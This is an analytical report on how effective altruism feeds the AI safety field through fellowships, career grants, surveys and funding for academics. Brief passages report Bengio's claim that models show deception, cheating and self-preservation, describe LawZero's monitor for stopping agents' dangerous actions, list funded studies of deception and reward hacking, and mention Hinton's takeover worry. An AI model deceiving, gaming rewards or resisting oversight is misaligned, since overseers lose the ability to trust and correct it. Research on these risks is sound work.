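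MATS reports that 80 percent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and that 10 percent founded an organization in the field. These rates are high, but MATS is very selective, and the people it picks might have succeeded anyway. Comparing applicants it barely accepted with those it barely rejected would be a better measure of the program's effect. Other fellowships probably do worse, particularly short or remote ones and those that admit people with less interest in the problem.

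The programs also feed into one another. In 2024 MATS recommended a list of strategy readings for its average scholar and expected that scholar to have already completed BlueDot's alignment course. The list began with an essay by Karnofsky on forecasting advanced AI. According to MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, BlueDot's chief executive mentors MATS participants who want to found a safety company or recruit more people to the field. Those participants can then apply to BlueDot for a grant.

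GovAI, which once shared a charity with the Centre for Effective Altruism, runs a summer fellowship in AI policy. Two of the people who praise it in Bergal's post, Catherine Brewer and Julian Hazell, now choose AI governance grants at Coefficient. Brewer found 80,000 Hours before university, joined the EA group at Oxford, did a summer fellowship in Cambridge and then went to GovAI. Hazell credits both GovAI and a Coefficient career grant. These fellowships train some of Coefficient's staff as well as researchers.

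The Horizon fellowship places technical specialists in US government offices and think tanks, and received early funding from Open Philanthropy. ARENA, a bootcamp in London, teaches the engineering skills used in safety research and drew on an earlier bootcamp run by Redwood Research. Neither program needs participants to accept EA's views about doing good, because congressional offices want people who understand the technology and research teams want people who can run experiments.

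The Anthropic Fellows program differs from the others because an AI company runs it. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* reports a stipend of $2,100 a week and says that more than 40 percent of fellows were hired full-time. The hiring rate is unreliable because the page is a secondary summary and does not say who hired them. The program could continue if every EA donor left the field, but some of its applicants come through courses those donors support. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6*, the careers section of its technical course, suggests the program as a next step. Anthropic has also added a paid residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, according to Larkin.

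### The career-transition grants

Until September 2026, Coefficient gave grants directly to people who wanted to change careers. The grants could cover graduate study, unpaid internships or a few months of independent study, and were open to applicants in every country. Applicants had to explain how their plans could reduce global catastrophic risks or otherwise improve the long-term future. Coefficient especially wanted people who had "deeply engaged" with these issues, and it referred applicants to 80,000 Hours for examples of suitable careers. The EA opportunities board listed the program as *Career Development and Transition Funding* in the category "Building effective altruism."

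Coefficient looked for career changes where its money would make a difference, and said it might reject promising people who could get equivalent funding elsewhere. But the grants were not always necessary for a change to happen. Bryce Cai, a startup founder who now tests AI systems for biological risks, estimated that his move would have taken several months longer without the grant.

BlueDot took over from Coefficient in stages. In April 2026 it had a smaller program of its own, open only to its students, alumni, facilitators and active community members, according to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*. Recipients had to work on the transition full-time, send weekly updates and have a longer conversation every three months. In May BlueDot began evaluating Coefficient's applications jointly with Coefficient, which still made the final decisions. BlueDot took over fully on September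 4.

According to its *Grants* page, BlueDot Impact offers $20,000 to $200,000 to people moving full-time into AI safety or biosecurity, and has made 84 such grants worth $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000. Applicants no longer need to have taken a BlueDot course. Decisions take 12 days on average, according to Manifund, whereas Coefficient aimed for six weeks. But BlueDot cannot send money to several countries, including China and India, so some people who could have applied to Coefficient are now excluded.

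Since the handover, BlueDot's staff have chosen the recipients instead of Coefficient's, but the source of the money has changed less, because Coefficient gave BlueDot a grant to support the program. The new description also leaves out the long-term future, so an applicant who worries about AI causing a disaster in five years, and has no view about the distant future, can now apply without putting that worry in longtermist terms.

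### What the funder's surveys found

The most detailed evidence on how people entered the field before 2023 comes from two surveys that Coefficient (then Open Philanthropy) ran in 2020 and 2023. Each asked a few hundred people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had influenced their careers. The respondents included employees of AI companies, staff of technical, policy and training organizations, and promising people early in their careers. One part of the survey asked for the four most important influences without suggesting any answers, so people could name a partner or their own curiosity as well as an organization.

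The percentages Bergal published come from the 2023 survey, which had 329 respondents. The table gives the most common answers and several others relevant to EA's role.

| Influence | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
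| Lightcone, which runs LessWrong | 15 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| EA Forum | 11 | 3% |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | 6 | 2% |
| SERI MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online | 5 | 2% |

The shares cannot be added up, because one person could give four answers. Seven of the answers are plainly connected with EA: 80,000 Hours, the conferences, the EA Forum, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the writing of MacAskill, Singer and Ord. They received 164 mentions in total. The proportion of respondents who named at least one of the seven lies between 20 percent, if the same people gave most of these answers, and 50 percent, if nobody named more than one.

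University groups are the largest category and the hardest to classify. Bergal says student and local groups have mostly focused on either AI safety or EA, and the table does not separate the two kinds. If all the university groups were EA groups, between 25 and 75 percent of respondents named at least one EA influence. This range is too wide to show that EA brought in most of the field, but it would be hard to argue from these answers that EA was a minor influence.

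Coefficient had a direct interest in the result. It ran the surveys partly to evaluate its own grants and partly to decide how much to value capacity-building. In 2023, 60 percent of respondents named at least one program or organization that Bergal's team was funding. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and the post uses the surveys to encourage more people to work on such programs. Bergal acknowledges that the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that do capacity-building, and that people who knew who was asking may have been more likely to think of projects Coefficient funded.

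Both problems probably inflate the role of EA programs. But the survey could also miss some of that role, since a respondent who named a friend might have met that friend at an EA conference. The survey also covered people working on other catastrophic risks, such as pandemics, so its percentages do not apply to AI safety alone.

A program can also influence people who would have entered the field without it. Brewer thinks meeting people in Oxford who already cared about AI safety may have saved about six months. Hazell would probably have reached AI governance eventually without the grant and fellowship. Hobbhahn's claim about Apollo is much stronger. Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, likewise considers the Harvard AI safety group and a chance to intern at Redwood essential to his path. Losing the programs would have slowed the field's growth if most people in the survey resembled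 Brewer and Hazell, but it would have left the field without some of its current people and organizations if most resembled Hobbhahn and Kaufman.

### Whether growth dilutes EA influence or extends it

The 2023 survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, before most of the growth in training. MATS and the online version of AGI Safety Fundamentals had 11 mentions between them, probably because they were so new. Bergal thinks that many more people came to AI safety through EA before 2023, and that people now more often encounter AI safety directly. Bergal funds training programs and is well placed to notice such a change, but this is an impression, with no percentage given.

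The nine career stories in Bergal's post illustrate both routes. Five people mention an EA group, event or organization on their way into the field: Brewer, Kidd, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, the event organizer Rachel Weinberg and the video host Aric Floyd. The other four came mainly through AI safety groups, books or workshops, but each also received EA-linked help. Hobbhahn received his grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, Kaufman and Max Nadeau interned at Redwood, and Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, received a book by Toby Ord on arriving at Harvard. Bergal chose the nine stories partly to illustrate the value of such programs, so five out of nine is not an estimate for the field. The stories do show that people who enter by another route can still receive EA money or books at an important moment.

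As the field grows, the share of its staff who came through EA can fall even as their number rises. Suppose that half of the 1,100 people in McAleese's count came through EA, and that 1,000 fellowship graduates now join them, a fifth of whom also came through EA. The share falls from 50 to 36 percent, while the number rises from 550 to 750. A typical colleague would be less likely to hold EA beliefs, but someone looking for an effective altruist to run a new project would have more people to choose from.

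EA-linked organizations influence the field through whom they select, which headcounts don't measure. When a fellowship admits 3 percent of 2,000 applicants, small differences in what the reviewers value can change who gets in. Chance also matters a great deal, because reviewers have little time for each application and programs that seem similar from outside can look for quite different people. This limits how precisely any funder could shape the field through its grantees, even if it wanted to.

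EA ties probably matter more in jobs without a standard training route. Most fellowships select for research skills, but organizations also struggle to find people to run events, manage staff and start new programs. These jobs often require knowing the field and its people well, and applicants who haven't done a research fellowship may need personal connections to be noticed. EA community organizers are among the few people outside the field who have done similar work. Even with thousands of research trainees from outside EA, the field could still rely on former EA organizers to recruit and select the next group.

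Coefficient Giving also still funds explicitly EA programs. It says EA-affiliated advising and fellowship programs were the most common recipients in its 2026 round of grants to groups that help people into careers with high social impact. That round covered many causes besides AI.

If Coefficient stopped funding capacity-building, company programs such as Anthropic's and the free readings and courses already online could continue. MATS, BlueDot and many university groups would have to find other donors or shrink. One commenter on Bergal's post expects Anthropic's newly rich employees to bring so much money into AI safety that capable people become the main shortage. Those employees might fund the training programs, which for now still rely heavily on Coefficient.

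## How AI safety workers describe their own ties to effective altruism

No published survey gives a reliable figure for how many AI safety workers consider themselves effective altruists. The closest surveys either lacked this question or reached only small groups, including many people EA organizers already knew. They suggest that contact with EA was common among established researchers a few years ago. In 2023, most of a small group of experts thought EA improved people's safety work, though most also wanted EA-branded organizations working on AI safety to drop the brand.

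### The AE Studio surveys

AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, ran two online surveys in 2024, one for technical alignment researchers and one for effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment. About 125 researchers and 250 effective altruists responded, almost all after seeing posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. AE Studio gave $40 to charity for each respondent who was either a grant-funded alignment researcher or an effective altruist spending more than five hours a week on a particular cause.

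The published results include no question about whether the alignment researchers considered themselves effective altruists. AE Studio asked each group how much they had engaged with their own community, either alignment or EA. It also asked both groups how involved they were in alignment, and their answers differed sharply. AE Studio took this as strong evidence that it had reached two separate groups, though it accepted that some overlap was unavoidable. But the question could only show how many of the effective altruists worked on alignment, not how many of the alignment researchers were effective altruists.

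About 80 percent of the effective altruists described themselves as politically progressive, compared with about 55 percent of the alignment researchers. Men outnumbered women by about two to one among the effective altruists and by almost nine to one among the researchers. The effective altruists scored higher on compassion, and the researchers put more weight on liberty. These differences don't show how many alignment researchers are effective altruists, because the surveys compared the researchers with effective altruists who don't work on alignment.

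Readers also disagreed about whom the survey of researchers represented. One person who had started the survey but abandoned it expected the respondents to be mostly junior people on the edge of the field, often without full-time jobs in it. They thought busy, senior researchers would ignore a questionnaire from a little-known company. AE Studio replied that about 80 percent of the respondents had funding for their work and about 75 percent had been doing it for more than a year. It also listed about two dozen places where they worked, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Redwood Research and METR.

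The reply shows that the sample included working researchers, but an organization needed only one respondent to appear on the list. Nobody who named an employer worked at Google DeepMind or Britain's government institute. The researchers' choices of charity also give the critic some support. Of the 93 donations that AE Studio made for them, 63 went to AI Safety Camp or MATS, two programs for people entering the field. One would expect that pattern if many respondents had recently been trainees, though experienced researchers may also want to support training.

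### Experts whom EA organizers already knew

The most direct questions about EA come from a survey for the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum, a planning meeting. The organizers wrote to 54 AI safety experts at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, MIRI and GovAI, and 19 replied. Eight worked only on technical safety, eight only on governance or strategy, and three on both. Justen, Base and Li, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, analyzed the answers.

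A majority of respondents agreed that most EA-branded organizations wanting to contribute to AI safety should drop the EA brand. A majority also wanted separate student groups for EA and AI safety at the top 20 universities, though respondents were less certain about the top 100. The governance specialists agreed most strongly that AI safety should include many more people who are "not into EA," as global health and animal welfare already do. This suggests they thought the field had too few such people in 2023. The experts disagreed on whether to make some EA principles a core part of the field.

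The organizers also asked whether, among equally talented people, engaging with EA (something like attending an EA conference or being active in a student group) "generally makes their AI safety work better or worse." Fourteen people answered, averaging 4.9 on a scale that apparently ran from 1 to 7. Those who thought EA helped credited its good reasoning habits, sensible priorities and willingness to take risks seriously. But respondents also said it could make people look like cult members or steer promising researchers into abstract, unproductive work.

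Another question was "how do non-EAs doing important AI safety work view EA?" The 13 answers averaged 4.0, with as many favorable as unfavorable and several neutral. This is secondhand evidence, since the non-EAs themselves did not answer. A respondent who gets on well with EA organizers may mostly know non-EAs who do too.

The way respondents were selected is a bigger problem than the tiny sample. If the 14 people who rated EA's effect on safety work had been a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average would run from about 4.3 to 5.5, still on the favorable side of the midpoint. The organizers were more worried about whom they had invited. Justen and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as the opinions of experts whom the Centre's longer-serving staff already knew, not of the whole field, and point out that the Centre is less likely to know experts who think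 EA makes safety work worse. Selection is a weaker explanation for the view that EA should drop its brand, because people friendly to EA had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

A more recent survey has the same selection problem and did not ask about EA. In February 2026, 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, which the Centre for Effective Altruism runs, answered questions about the chance of human extinction, the arrival of human-level AI and where to direct resources. One critic objected that the organizers had chosen attendees partly for their agreement with a cluster of views common in EA and its shared offices, and guessed that this cluster represented about 30 percent of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Another reader named several other clusters, including academic machine learning, MIRI, Anthropic and the campaign to pause AI. If the 30 percent guess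 is roughly right, a survey of such an event provides little evidence about most of the field.

### Eleven career interviews

Interviews give more detail about how people encounter EA, but they cover far fewer people. Around 2022, an interviewer asked eleven AI safety researchers how they had entered the field. All were at least familiar with EA or rationalism, and most were active in at least one of the two communities. Three said that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had strongly influenced their decision to work on safety, and three said the same of material from 80,000 Hours.

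The result does not separate EA from rationalism, so it fits the broad definition of an EA link better than the strict one. The distinction matters because people came to the field by different routes. Stephen Casper was interested in EA in high school and joined an EA club at university. Justin Shovelain was reading Eliezer Yudkowsky and others on a mailing list in about 2003, years before EA had a name. An article on the popular blog *Wait But Why* first convinced Ondrej Bajgar that AI was important, and he then grew worried about its long-term effects while attending mainstream AI conferences.

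Familiarity is also a weak kind of tie. A person can know about EA without being an effective altruist, and anyone who worked on AI safety in 2022 would have had trouble avoiding it. The interviewer warned that the eleven were not a random sample and had all succeeded in entering the field. Even in a random sample, eleven out of eleven would be compatible with more than a quarter of all safety researchers knowing neither community.

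### How many effective altruists put AI first

There is much better data on the reverse question of how much effective altruists care about AI. For *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss analyzed about 1,850 responses to a survey of the EA community. About 70 percent of respondents considered risks from AI a top or near-top priority for resources, including 35 percent who considered them a top priority. AI was level with global health and poverty as the highest-rated cause, after rising steadily for years.

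People who were more involved in EA rated AI more highly. Respondents who described themselves as highly or considerably engaged would give 38.9 percent of EA's resources to longtermist causes, including global catastrophic risks, while less engaged respondents would give 29.7 percent. An organization that recruits people who are heavily involved in EA will therefore meet more people who care about AI than one that recruits people who are less involved.

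The effective altruists AE Studio surveyed rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, although they expected other effective altruists to put AI first. A member of the EA Survey team objected that larger samples showed strong support for AI work, particularly among people employed by EA organizations. AE Studio asked how promising each cause was, while the EA Survey team asked how much priority it should have. AE Studio also aimed its survey at effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment, which would leave out many of those most worried about AI. The EA Survey is therefore the better guide to the movement as a whole.

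Neither survey shows what proportion of AI safety workers are effective altruists. In the survey of effective altruists, 35 percent of the 1,850 respondents, or about 650 people, considered AI the world's most important problem. That is more than half of the roughly 1,100 full-time equivalents that Stephen McAleese counted in the AI safety field in 2025, but people who hold this view may work in other fields. If half of the 650 worked full-time on AI safety, they would fill about 30 percent of the field's posts, and if a tenth did, about 6 percent. Effective altruists who work in the field but did not take the survey would add to either figure.

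### Why self-description can mislead

The surveys of safety workers recruited mostly through EA or rationalist channels, which tends to overstate EA's share of the field. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 people, 300 are effective altruists. A survey posted on the EA Forum gets answers from 60 percent of them and 15 percent of everyone else. The sample then contains 180 effective altruists and 105 others, so a field that is 30 percent EA appears to be 63 percent EA. Advertising the survey more widely on the same website would not solve the problem, because the people missing from the sample don't read that site. Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey of influences on people's careers has a similar bias.

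A second distortion works in the opposite direction. People had more reason to avoid calling themselves effective altruists after FTX collapsed in November 2022, and still more in 2026. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that prominent members of the Trump administration had made EA a target. By November that year, AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) described accusations of cult-like behavior and alarmism. The AE Studio and Meta Coordination Forum surveys came before these attacks, so fewer of the same people might admit to EA ties if surveyed again.

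Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, writes that much of the movement "isn't speaking up" during these attacks. Olvera is open about having read a book about EA and then flown from a diplomatic posting in West Africa to California for the movement's 2017 conference. People who keep quiet in public might still answer an anonymous survey honestly, so their silence is not good evidence that they would lie about their ties. But the incentive to hide a tie varies by employer. A scientist at the American government's testing center has much more to lose from being labeled an effective altruist than one at a Berkeley nonprofit whose main donor also funds EA. Comparing answers from the two workplaces could therefore exaggerate the real difference in their staff's ties to EA, even if the answers look honest.

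The risk of damage to their reputation could also make trends in how people describe themselves misleading. West, who has worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism and METR, thinks bad publicity about EA has tracked the movement's influence quite closely. If so, people would be most reluctant to use the label when EA was most powerful. The number of self-described effective altruists could then fall while the movement achieves more.

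The third difficulty is that many people answer neither yes nor no when asked whether they are effective altruists. They call themselves "EA-adjacent," or others do. The term can describe someone who works with effective altruists but rejects their philosophy, someone who accepts the philosophy but avoids the community, a former member, or a current member who would prefer not to say so. If 25 of 100 safety workers say they are effective altruists, 30 say they are EA-adjacent and 45 say they are neither, EA's share is 25 percent or 55 percent, depending on whether the researcher counts the EA-adjacent group.

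Caleb Parikh's comment on Koehler's memo shows how broadly the term can be applied. Parikh named thirteen influential people who had written on the EA Forum and called them "at the very least EA-adjacent." They included Yudkowsky, whose work on AI predates the movement. Critics of EA also have reason to post on the forum, so a survey that counted people this way would overcount effective altruists.

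One anonymous participant quoted in the memo described a more ambiguous tie to EA. This person did not think about EA's subjects in particularly moral terms and preferred to speak of "problems and opportunities," but found that trying to rank those problems often led to people and projects associated with EA. Someone like this could reasonably answer yes, no or "adjacent," depending on how the question was phrased.

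A survey taken today would count former members, such as those *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes, as outside EA, even if the movement had trained them and introduced them to their colleagues. Their answers would therefore hide their EA origins. But they stayed in the field after giving up the label, which is direct evidence that their work does not depend on identifying with EA.

### How the figure changes with the workplace

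In an October 2025 reply to Holly Elmore, West gave his impression that effective altruists usually made up less than 25 percent of the trust and safety teams at leading AI companies. He put their share at more than 80 percent on the "scrappiest/least glamorous" AI safety projects he had worked on.

These are informal impressions, and West did not explain how he decided who counted. He probably knew the people on his own projects much better than the staff of several large companies, so he may have missed some effective altruists at the companies. Trust and safety teams also deal largely with customers who misuse a product. The people who align a company's models or test them for dangerous abilities may have quite different backgrounds, so the 25 percent figure may not apply to a company's safety staff as a whole.

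The gap between the two figures is still large enough that a survey could mislead by sampling too many people from one kind of workplace. Suppose that exactly 25 percent of the people in one kind of workplace and 80 percent in the other are effective altruists. A sample of 80 people from the first and 20 from the second would be 36 percent EA, while a sample with those proportions reversed would be 69 percent EA, even if both surveys asked the same question and everyone answered honestly.

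An exchange in Koehler's memo also raises the question of whose work matters most. One participant thought that many of the most exciting people in AI safety had come through EA, even after other routes opened. Another replied that this depends heavily on how excited one is about people from outside EA who work at AI companies, particularly Anthropic. Someone who thinks the most important safety work happens inside companies might give more weight to West's lower figure, while someone who values small independent projects would give more to the higher one, and a survey can't settle which of them is right.

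### A survey that would settle the matter

A better survey would find respondents through a list of workplaces instead of a website. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* has about 115 entries and could supply most of that list, but the researchers would need to add more company teams, university laboratories and Chinese groups. They would also have to ask people at each workplace whether they work on severe harm from AI, and the answers would replace McAleese's estimates with data.

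The researchers could then pick people at random within each type of workplace and report results for companies, governments, universities and nonprofits separately. An organization with no stake in the answer should send the invitations. The invitations should not mention EA, because the subject might attract its supporters and critics but not interest other people. If 400 people out of a field of 1,100 answered, the margin of error from random sampling would be only about 4 percentage points.

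Getting people to reply would be harder. If 60 percent of those invited responded and 40 percent of them said they were effective altruists, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 24 to 64 percent, depending on how many of the people who didn't respond were effective altruists. Only 35 percent of those invited replied to the Meta Coordination Forum survey. Paying participants and following up by telephone would probably improve accuracy more than inviting another thousand people online.

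A single question about identity would also be too crude. The survey would need to separate the label from contact, beliefs and money.

| Question | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Do you consider yourself an effective altruist now, and did you five years ago? | Current use of the label, and how many people dropped it but stayed in the field |
| How engaged are you with EA, from not at all to highly? | Degrees of involvement that "EA-adjacent" conceals |
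| Do you agree with each of these statements about how to do good? | EA beliefs among people who may reject the name |
| Has an EA-linked donor paid for your training or current job? | Financial ties, whatever the person believes |
| If you rejected EA's ideas tomorrow, would you change jobs? | Whether those ideas keep the person in the field |

The engagement question could use the EA Survey's five-point scale, which would let the researchers compare safety workers with the movement as a whole. They should check answers to the question about money against published grants, because a student on a free course may not know who paid for it.

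Survey researchers can estimate how common an embarrassing answer is without asking anyone to admit to it. They give half the sample a list of harmless statements and ask how many are true of them, but not which ones. The other half gets the same list plus the sensitive statement, in this case "I consider myself an effective altruist." The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies. If the averages were 1.9 and 2.3, the estimate would be 40 percent.

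The AI safety field may be too small for this technique to work well. With 200 people in each group and typical variation in their answers, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points, so the technique would detect concealment only if it were very common. A credible promise of anonymity, combined with the question about the past, would probably be more useful. People who fear the label today may be more willing to say that they used it five years ago, and their careers since then would show whether they needed the label to stay in the field.

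## Academic machine learning researchers and who pays for their safety work

Several of the best-known academics in AI safety became worried about AI for reasons of their own and then accepted money from EA-linked donors. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, has since found much larger backers in the Canadian and German governments. Most other academics seem to work without EA money. Probably at least 70 percent of university papers on AI safety at the leading machine learning conferences have no EA-linked funding.

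An academic can come to AI safety independently of EA and still rely on EA-linked donors. If EA vanished, that academic might have to let staff go, while one who also came independently but has other funders would hardly be affected. If EA-linked programs recruit academics in the first place, the field depends on EA for its next generation of researchers as well as for its current budgets.

| Researchers | What brought them in | Who pays for the safety work |
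|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Their own concern | EA-linked donors paid to launch the center |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Their own concern | An EA-linked donor supports the advocacy |
| Yoshua Bengio | Their own concern | Mixed donors at first, now mainly governments |
| Jacob Tsimerman | Their own concern | An EA-linked donor |
| Mathematicians visiting Tsimerman's institute | An EA-funded program | An EA-linked donor |
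| Zico Kolter's group | Research on robustness | Mainly a donor outside EA |

### Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton

In 1995, sixteen years before EA had a name, the first edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook discussed what might happen if AI researchers succeeded. But when Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016, Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to launch it, followed by the $11 million grant in 2021. Russell was a Berkeley professor long before either grant, so the money mattered mainly for the center's students and staff. The 2021 grant covered five years, so CHAI needs a renewal or other donors from 2026.

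CHAI also takes in people whom EA money has helped to retrain. Alexandra Souly, for example, interned there after receiving a career grant from Coefficient Giving. CHAI also has some influence on SFF, another funder in EA networks, since Manifund lists it as a member of the panel that SFF consults about disputed grants.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for research on neural networks, began campaigning about AI in 2023 after leaving the private sector. He worries about criminals and other bad actors, mass unemployment, and AI "taking over because it's a better form of intelligence," according to the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026). In January 2026, Good Ventures gave the university $700,000 to fund his public role rather than research. He had already been speaking out for more than two years, so the gift probably affects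 how much he can do rather than whether he does it.

Hinton also told the university that "philanthropists are funding most" of AI safety, because only one percent of corporate investment goes to it. These claims are hard to reconcile. If companies invest $200 billion a year in AI, one percent is $2 billion, which is more than Manifund's thirteen funders expect to give in 2026.

Toronto's other safety work has different backers. The institute that hosts Hinton's work began in 2019 with a gift from the Schwartz Reisman Foundation. Roger Grosse holds one of its chairs. He traces unexpected AI behavior to the training data that caused it and also works on Anthropic's alignment team.

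### Yoshua Bengio and LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, says he took a new scientific direction in 2023 "after recognising the rapid progress made by private labs," according to Verdict's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero*. Mila, the Montreal institute he founded, had already received EA money in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave it $2.4 million for safety research. The grant may have made him more familiar with the subject, but he says the companies' progress changed his mind.

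Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI* quotes him explaining that leading models showed growing signs of "deception, cheating, lying, hacking, self-preservation." LawZero is building what it calls Scientist AI, which is meant to understand the world rather than act in it. It could check the actions AI agents are about to take and stop dangerous ones.

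LawZero started with nearly $30 million. The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems* lists Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation as supporters, and describes many of them as part of the EA movement. That description is too sweeping, because only Open Philanthropy meets the strict rule for an EA link. Tallinn and FLI meet the broad one, although FLI says it is not affiliated with EA. Schmidt Sciences meets neither. The community foundation manages money for many donors, so we can't tell from its name who gave. Without knowing how much each supporter gave, we can't tell whether EA's share of the $30 million was small or large.

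A grant from the Gates Foundation in August 2025 brought the total to more than $35 million, according to LawZero, and Nvidia donated computing in July 2026. In September, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million, or about US$210 million (LawZero, 2026). If they pay all of it, governments will have supplied about 86 percent of the money LawZero has raised, leaving at most 14 percent from EA-linked donors. The governments would overtake all the earlier donors combined by paying just a sixth of what they promised.

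LawZero has therefore gone from depending partly on philanthropists to depending heavily on two governments. It chose to be a nonprofit partly to be "insulated from market and government pressures," according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026). The governments have their own aims. The money will pay for an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, presented it as a way to strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity."

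The early donors may still have been important, because they backed LawZero fifteen months before the governments did, when it had little to show except Bengio's reputation. His reputation might have been enough to attract other donors, but a less famous professor could hardly count on finding them.

### Mathematicians and cryptographers

Jacob Tsimerman, the mathematician whose institute received $10 million from Coefficient, had watched AI with growing concern for a decade, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper on ways AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all people. He wants mathematicians involved because "we don't have the right ideas yet to make a safe superintelligence," and they are used to problems whose answers nobody knows. In July 2026 he won the Fields Medal, then took leave from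 the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He considers the subject the most important issue of our time, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*.

Tsimerman plainly did not need an EA program to interest him in AI safety, but his colleagues might. His Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with AI engineers and researchers (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*). The first full semester starts in January 2027. A full group of 30 would be larger than CHAI's technical staff of about 18.

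If Coefficient withdrew its funding, Tsimerman could probably continue at a university or a company, but most of the thirty would presumably stay with their own mathematics. MAISI could become an important way for EA money to bring established academics into the field, even if its founder and visitors have no interest in the movement.

Cryptographers have started a similar project in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The founders of the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) are Shafi Goldwasser, another Turing Award winner, the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan, and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team. They argue from the history of cryptography, in which early codes were repeatedly broken and repaired until researchers defined security precisely and invented methods that provably met the definition. RESI hopes to do the same for AI. This reasoning does not obviously draw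 on EA or on philosophical arguments about the long-run future.

### Schmidt Sciences and the multi-agent call

Schmidt Sciences is the clearest example of a philanthropic funder outside EA that pays academics to work on AI safety. In February 2025 it announced $10 million for 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each (*New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025). It thinks companies have weak incentives to do basic safety research because the benefits are spread widely and may take years to appear. *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* therefore describes this research as a public good and academics as "underleveraged" in producing it.

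The 27 projects vary in how closely they match the concerns of the narrower field. Some study deception, the long-term behavior of AI agents or the removal of harmful abilities from models. One aims to develop a guardrail for leading models as a step toward a "cautious Scientist AI," Bengio's approach. Others deal with privacy, software verification or whether test questions have leaked into training data. The program lists another 20 projects on models that use extra computing to reason before they answer. Some of these study reward hacking or whether reading a model's written reasoning makes the model safer.

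Schmidt Sciences ran three calls for proposals in 2026, on trustworthy AI, interpretability and multi-agent safety, and all had closed by August. Decisions on the first two were due in the summer, but Manifund had found no announced winners by November 1. Michael Belinsky's move to the OpenAI Foundation may have slowed the process.

The trustworthy AI call offered much larger grants than the 2025 program, with one tier of up to $1 million and another of $1 million to $5 million or more. Schmidt Sciences expects to give the field only about $20 million in 2026, so four $5 million grants could use up the year's money. These details come from *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, a notice on an EA opportunities board. EA networks thus helped find applicants for a program they do not fund.

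They also help advise it through Ajeya Cotra and JueYan Zhang, who hold two of the five seats on its advisory board. The other members are the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang, Yonadav Shavit, and Mark Greaves of Schmidt Sciences. But a professor with one of these grants would still keep it if every EA donor left the field.

Schmidt Sciences ran the multi-agent call jointly with Google DeepMind and three other funders. Researchers could apply for up to $300,000, or for $300,000 to $1 million, over one or two years. The $10 million available would pay for ten projects at the highest amount. Of the five funders, the Cooperative AI Foundation has the closest link to EA, because Macroscopic, then under a different name, endowed it. The other four could probably continue without the foundation, so a grantee would have some connection to EA money but depend little on it.

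### Who pays three university groups

Zico Kolter's group at Carnegie Mellon University can draw on support from several sources. Kolter welcomed his Schmidt grant as a chance to study "fundamental scientific challenges underlying AI safety and robustness," according to the university's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*. The program also offers its grantees computing from the Center for AI Safety, which is EA-linked under the broad rule, and access to OpenAI's models. Kolter also sits on OpenAI's board. His ties to the AI industry are therefore stronger than any tie to EA these arrangements create.

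Daniel Kang and Bo Li, computer science professors at the University of Illinois, each run a project in the same Schmidt program (Adams 2025, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*). Maksym Andriushchenko's group at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, instead has $1 million from Coefficient to study the safety of AI agents and ways of testing leading models. That is nearly three times the average Schmidt award of 2025. Schmidt Sciences funds work on many of the same topics, so the group could plausibly find another donor, though perhaps not one as generous.

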